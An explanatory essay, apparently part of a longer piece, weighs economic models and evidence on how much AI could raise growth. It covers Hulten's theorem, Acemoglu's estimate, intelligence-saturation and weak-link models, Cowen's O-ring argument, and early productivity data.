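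Hulten's theorem is a more general rule for small improvements. In an efficient, competitive economy, when one industry becomes more productive, the whole economy's productivity rises by the industry's percentage gain times its sales as a share of national income. If restaurants' sales are 4% of national income and restaurants become 5% more productive, the economy's productivity rises by 0.2%. This holds however easily people can swap one good for another, but only for small changes, because a large change alters the share itself.

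*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the price of computing has fallen faster than people have found uses for it. Each further improvement in computers therefore adds less to the economy as a whole.

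### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this kind of reasoning to estimate that AI would add only about 0.7% to American output over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out the steps:

1. Language models could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by the wages people earn for them.
2. Automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
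3. On these tasks, AI would save about 30% of labour costs. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%.

The 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. The estimate is a product, so moderate disagreements about its parts multiply. Doubling each of the 20%, the 23% and the 30% raises the result eightfold, to 5.5%. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in the same year and, according to Jones and Tonetti, concluded that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth every year, roughly ten times his estimate.

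Erdil considers 0.7% reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better", but objects that AI will not stay like that for ten years. The most important input is therefore the 20%, the share of tasks that the language models of 2023 could help with. If AI learns to do most of the other tasks, the forecast will be wrong even if its other inputs are precise.

### Intelligence with a fixed amount of physical work

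Kording and Marinescu reach a limit by a different route. Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Their theory of intelligence saturation depends on physical work and intelligence being complements. In their model, the economy's output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector and τ is the weight on the physical side. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. They are complements if it is negative and substitutes if it is between 0 and 1. The table shows output when τ is 0.5 and P stays at 1.

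| Intelligence, I | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Infinite | 2 | No limit |

With ρ at −1, the first doubling of intelligence raises output by a third, and all increases beyond tenfold together add less than a tenth. With ρ at 0.5, output grows without limit as intelligence increases, even with no more trucks or workers. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers is therefore about whether ρ is positive or negative, as Kording and Marinescu point out.

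Their physical sector includes surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court as well as manual work, because somebody has to be there in person. They estimate that it employs about 30% of American workers, based on a survey of who needs their feet or legs for the job.

Their baseline has ρ at −0.67 and τ at 0.2. When ρ is negative, the ceiling on output is τ^(1/ρ) times P. If P and I both start at 1, output can rise at most about elevenfold, so growth is bounded but still large. Ten times as much intelligence gives 4.4 times the output, and a hundred times as much gives 8.7 times.

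The elevenfold figure isn't a forecast, because it depends on the units in which P and I start, and because Kording and Marinescu chose τ to illustrate a particular path for wages, not from data. They also tried values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. With τ at 0.2, the ceiling is 5 times the starting output when ρ is −1 and almost ten million times when ρ is −0.1. So a negative ρ guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling is low only if ρ is well below zero.

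A larger economy needn't mean higher pay. In the baseline simulation, which holds the amount of AI fixed, wages rise at first as AI takes over intelligence tasks and later fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise and then level off.

### Evidence that the two are complements

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured ρ directly. They take their value from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines are more like a physical input and workers more like an intelligence input. The match is doubtful because many factory workers are employed mainly to do physical work.

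Their other evidence is historical. According to a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, research productivity (progress per researcher) falls by 8 to 10% a year. At that rate, a field needs twice as many researchers every seven or eight years to keep up its pace. Kording and Marinescu take this as a sign of diminishing returns to intelligence.

It may be one, but researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so each new generation faces harder problems. The finding could even support the other side, because if progress needs ever more researchers and universities can't train them fast enough, machines that can do research at all become more valuable.

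Medicine provides better evidence for saturation. Its research productivity has fallen since at least the 1980s, even as laboratories adopted computers. Clinical trials still took years, however quickly researchers could analyse the results. But the computers of the 1990s mostly stored data and did calculations rather than proposing drugs, so their effect on research is only a rough guide to what machines that can propose drugs might do.

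Computers' contribution to economic growth also peaked at no more than about one percentage point a year, in the 1990s and 2000s, when computing power was doubling about every two years. Both this and computers' falling share of business income are what we would expect if computing and everything else are complements. These two facts are the best evidence for a negative ρ, though they concern an earlier technology than AI.

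Usage records for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot show less use in transport, food preparation and healthcare support than in office jobs. But we can't infer from this how much a warehouse or a kitchen could gain from better planning.

### Weak links

A kitchen has one cook and one recipe, but an economy has thousands of tasks that depend on one another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which quotes them, imagines an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may merely double. (If each takes half the resources and people want them in fixed proportions, the exact figure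 is 1.98.)

The same logic applies to research. If a scientist has to read the literature and pipette fluids into test tubes, an AI system that reads instantly doesn't speed up the pipetting. Explosive growth is possible in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, but only if AI takes over everything, including the production of ideas.

Jones and Tonetti have tried to put numbers on this. They call a task a weak link if a shortage of it holds back the whole economy however well everything else goes. If tasks that earn a share s of all income become infinitely productive, and the output of the rest stays the same, total output rises to

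(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task can stand in for another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements. The formula matches the simple bound only when σ is exactly 0.5.

| Elasticity, σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of income) | Gain from infinite office work (a third of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
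| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, while Kording and Marinescu's ρ of −0.67 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.6. Both values come from research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Using 0.6 instead of 0.3 more than quadruples the gain from infinite office work.

Another reason to treat the 19% with care (Jones and Tonetti give 18%) is that the calculation leaves the other two thirds of the economy's output unchanged. It therefore assumes that office workers whose tasks AI takes over contribute nothing afterwards. If they moved into other work, and were as productive there as the people and equipment already doing it, the remaining output would grow by half and the total gain would be about 78%. Accountants would need time to retrain as nurses, and new nurses would need hospitals to work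 in, so the true figure would probably fall between 19% and 78%.

### Slow growth from fast machines

Jones and Tonetti also studied past growth, and their findings support the view that automating more tasks matters more than improving the machines for tasks already automated. A firm normally replaces workers with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch itself gains almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. The tasks still done by people would have been weak links, limiting how much the better machines could raise output.

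These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. That share can vary widely with the definition of automation, and one of their definitions gives zero because it counts only the moment a task switches to automation.

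They then ran the model forwards with two sets of assumptions.

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person by 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

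An "infinite" income marks the point where the model breaks down, because it includes no limits on land, energy or materials. Even so, the gains in the left-hand column are strikingly slow. Growth speeds up for at least 50 years, but after four decades people are only 13% richer than they would have been otherwise.

Both columns contain the same feedback loop. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines raise output. Growth eventually explodes if every 1% of extra growth in research spending produces more than 1% of extra growth in output. The return is about 2.06% with the computer industry's figures and 0.95% with those of American business. Since 0.95 is so close to 1, small errors in the data could reverse the conclusion for American business, although the difference in growth would take generations to appear.

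Charles Jones draws on this work in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist (2026) summarises the essay's outlook in the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

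In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's main scenarios. Most of the difference is about timing, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier. The formula doesn't determine when AI will be able to do a given task, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated.

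### Working with people

The economist Tyler Cowen is sceptical about growth but not about AI's abilities. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that in some kinds of work the worst performer sets the standard for everyone. If a basketball team has four superb defenders, the other side will keep giving the ball to whoever the fifth is guarding. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As AI improves, the worst performers in a team of people and machines will be the people, and much of the machines' extra intelligence will be wasted.

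Suppose a project has ten steps, every step has to succeed, and AI does nine of them. A person does the tenth and gets it right 80% of the time. If the AI gets each of its steps right 99% of the time, the project succeeds 73% of the time. Raising the AI to 99.9% per step increases that to 79%, and making it perfect would add less than one percentage point more.

This is a good argument as long as a person still does the tenth step. But it also gives the firm a strong reason to hand that step to a machine, because even a mediocre one that managed 90% would add more than any further improvement in the other nine. Cowen's case therefore applies best where the law, the customer or the nature of the work keeps people involved, and worst where an employer is free to reorganise.

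In one of his examples of the first kind, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but patients still have to wait for American regulators to approve them. (The drugs might improve even if their number did not, because a company could submit only its best ideas.) He also expects government, education and other slow adopters to make up a growing share of the economy as everything else gets cheaper. This is the cost disease that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, and it is the counterpart of Hulten's shrinking share.

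Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he says will compound to make the world very different in a few decades. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, income will be about 10% higher after 20 years than it would have been, and 16% higher after 30. That is a large gain, but "very different" seems too strong. He also notes that American growth has stayed remarkably close to 2% for a very long time, through electricity, cars and computers, and says he can't fully explain why. This pattern is a reason to be cautious about dramatic forecasts, though it doesn't prove that growth will stay near 2%.

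### Copies, robots and know-how

None of these models requires AI to be smarter than a person. Neither does the most straightforward reply to them, Smith's point that companies can copy AI workers, which applies even if each copy is only as good as an ordinary employee. In Noahpinion, he compares copying workers to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city, since a society can turn part of each year's output into more machine workers.

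In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) suggests adding such workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a new kind of labour that grows with investment. That could remove the main drag on growth, which is that human labour grows and improves slowly.

Copying refutes premise 3, because a million competent engineers are very valuable even if none of them is a genius. It does less to weaken premise 4, the claim that gains in single tasks add up to the overall curve. In Kording and Marinescu's model, a million copies raise I but not P. Output still approaches a ceiling because the copies need some means of acting on the world.

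In the model, the most that intelligence can add is proportional to physical output, P, so doubling P doubles that ceiling. Robots are the obvious way to raise P, but Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow. They cite partly forecast figures from the investment firm ARK, in which the average price of an industrial robot falls from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price therefore halves about every 13 years, while the price of a given AI task halves every six months.

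Robots can also become more useful without getting cheaper. If better AI lets an existing arm do ten jobs instead of one, its owner gets more physical work from the same hardware, and the arm's price understates the progress. Kording and Marinescu allow for capable robots by dividing the economy into work that machines can do and work that still needs people, and keeping the same formula. That is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. If the human part shrank to 5% of the economy, the bottleneck would still exist, but by the simple bound, output could be twenty times as high before it mattered.

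Smith's argument about tacit knowledge challenges a different assumption, that the physical sector's productivity stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu's equation can include a multiplier for how productively that sector uses its equipment and workers, but they hold it at 1. An AI system that learned the countless small tricks of good factories and taught them to bad ones would raise that multiplier. Smith imagines every company improving its processes five times as fast as now. Since many firms are far behind the best in their industry, this could bring large gains without any firm exceeding today's best practice. Those gains would end once the weaker firms caught up, unless the best firms kept improving. Smith's "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for people to grasp, could help them do so, but nobody knows how many of these exist, so no one can yet put a number on this effect in a growth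 model.

Coey adds that Jones and Tonetti spread innovation evenly across all tasks, while in practice a bottleneck attracts money. If construction holds back the whole economy, anyone who speeds it up will get rich, so AI researchers will have a strong incentive to try. But solving any hard problem tends to be rewarded, and housing has still been expensive for decades. Where the obstacle is a planning law, more research may not help. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to the models is much easier than building them.

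### Goods and tasks that are not on the list

The 1/(1 − s) bound takes the list of goods as given, but an invention can be worth far more than the cost of the thing it replaces because it can lead to new goods. Free candles would have saved a household in 1800 only what it spent on candles. The power lines that companies first built for electric light later ran refrigerators and washing machines, which nobody in 1800 could have included in the calculation.

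Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox at tilling the soil. They explain that when tasks are complements, adding a truly new essential task could reduce output, since it would be one more thing that could go wrong. They also tried a version of the model in which people value new varieties of goods, and report that it made many of the same predictions. Washing machines fit their approach fairly well, since people have always washed clothes, but it's harder to say which old task a video call with a grandchild abroad performs.

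Erdil objects because he thinks most of AI's future economic gains will come from existing tasks that AI can't do yet, so extrapolating from today's abilities will badly underestimate the total. As evidence, he cites the record of such forecasts. In 2013, an influential study of automation assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. A few years later, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions. In 2016, a table in the Harvard Business Review listed what AI could do but left out programming, mathematics, answering questions and making images.

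For tasks that no machine can do yet, Erdil would reason from the brain instead. A brain uses a known amount of computation and experience to do everything a person does, and AI developers can now match both for most tasks. They lack an equally efficient way to learn. Evolution found one using at most about 10^45 calculations. AI developers have used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 so far and might use a thousand times more by 2030. If the discovery is equally likely at every tenfold step between their current total and evolution's, their chance of making it by 2030 is at most about 20%, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the method.

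The assumption that every step is equally likely is arbitrary, and evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence in particular. But his main point doesn't depend on the 10%. In terms of the bound, his point is that s will grow. If AI takes over work that accounts for 10% of the economy's resources, it can add at most 11%. If it takes over 90%, the same formula gives a tenfold limit. Machines' recent success with open mathematical problems, which hardly anyone would have counted as exposed work in 2023, is a small example of s growing, though it doesn't show that machines will soon be able to lay bricks.

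### What the productivity figures show

So far, the measured effects of AI have been much larger in studies of particular jobs than in studies of whole economies. The job studies that Kording and Marinescu collect found that generative AI raised productivity by 15 to 56%. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and adopting chatbots did not change how many people firms employed. In an American survey from late 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their time, which comes to 1.4% across all workers.

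These results are consistent with intelligence saturation, as Kording and Marinescu say, but saturation isn't needed to explain them. If a tool makes people 40% faster at tasks that take up a fifth of their time, and a quarter of workers use it, each user saves 5.7% of their time and the workforce as a whole saves 1.4%. Those are almost exactly the American figures, and the only limit in this example is that AI helps some people with some of their work. Erdil would expect the same numbers. Kording and Marinescu also mention a report that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced custom AI tools, but that seems to show slow adoption rather than saturation.

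A time saving of 1.4% is also not so small by the standards of the debate. Labour earns about 65% of American business income, so if people turned all the time they saved into extra work, output would rise by about 0.9%. Acemoglu had expected 0.7% after ten years, and the survey took place within two years of ChatGPT's release. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's effect, because people may misjudge how much time they save or not use it for work.

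The evidence for 2026 is thinner. That summer, after AI had begun to solve famous problems in mathematics, Smith wrote in Noahpinion that American productivity growth was decently robust but nothing really amazing, and saw no significant disruption to employment. This roughly matches Cowen's forecast, though an extra half a percentage point of growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. It also matches Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario. Their fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, so the American economy as a whole evidently isn't improving like the computer industry yet.

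Most of AI's critics and enthusiasts could accept these numbers, because both expect AI to have little effect in the early years. They disagree about what should happen as AI gets cheaper. If AI is confined to its present tasks and those tasks complement the rest, its share of national income should eventually shrink, as the share of computers has since 2000. If its share keeps rising while prices fall, AI is either replacing physical inputs or spreading to many more tasks, and in both cases the limit on what it can add to the economy will be higher than it looks today.
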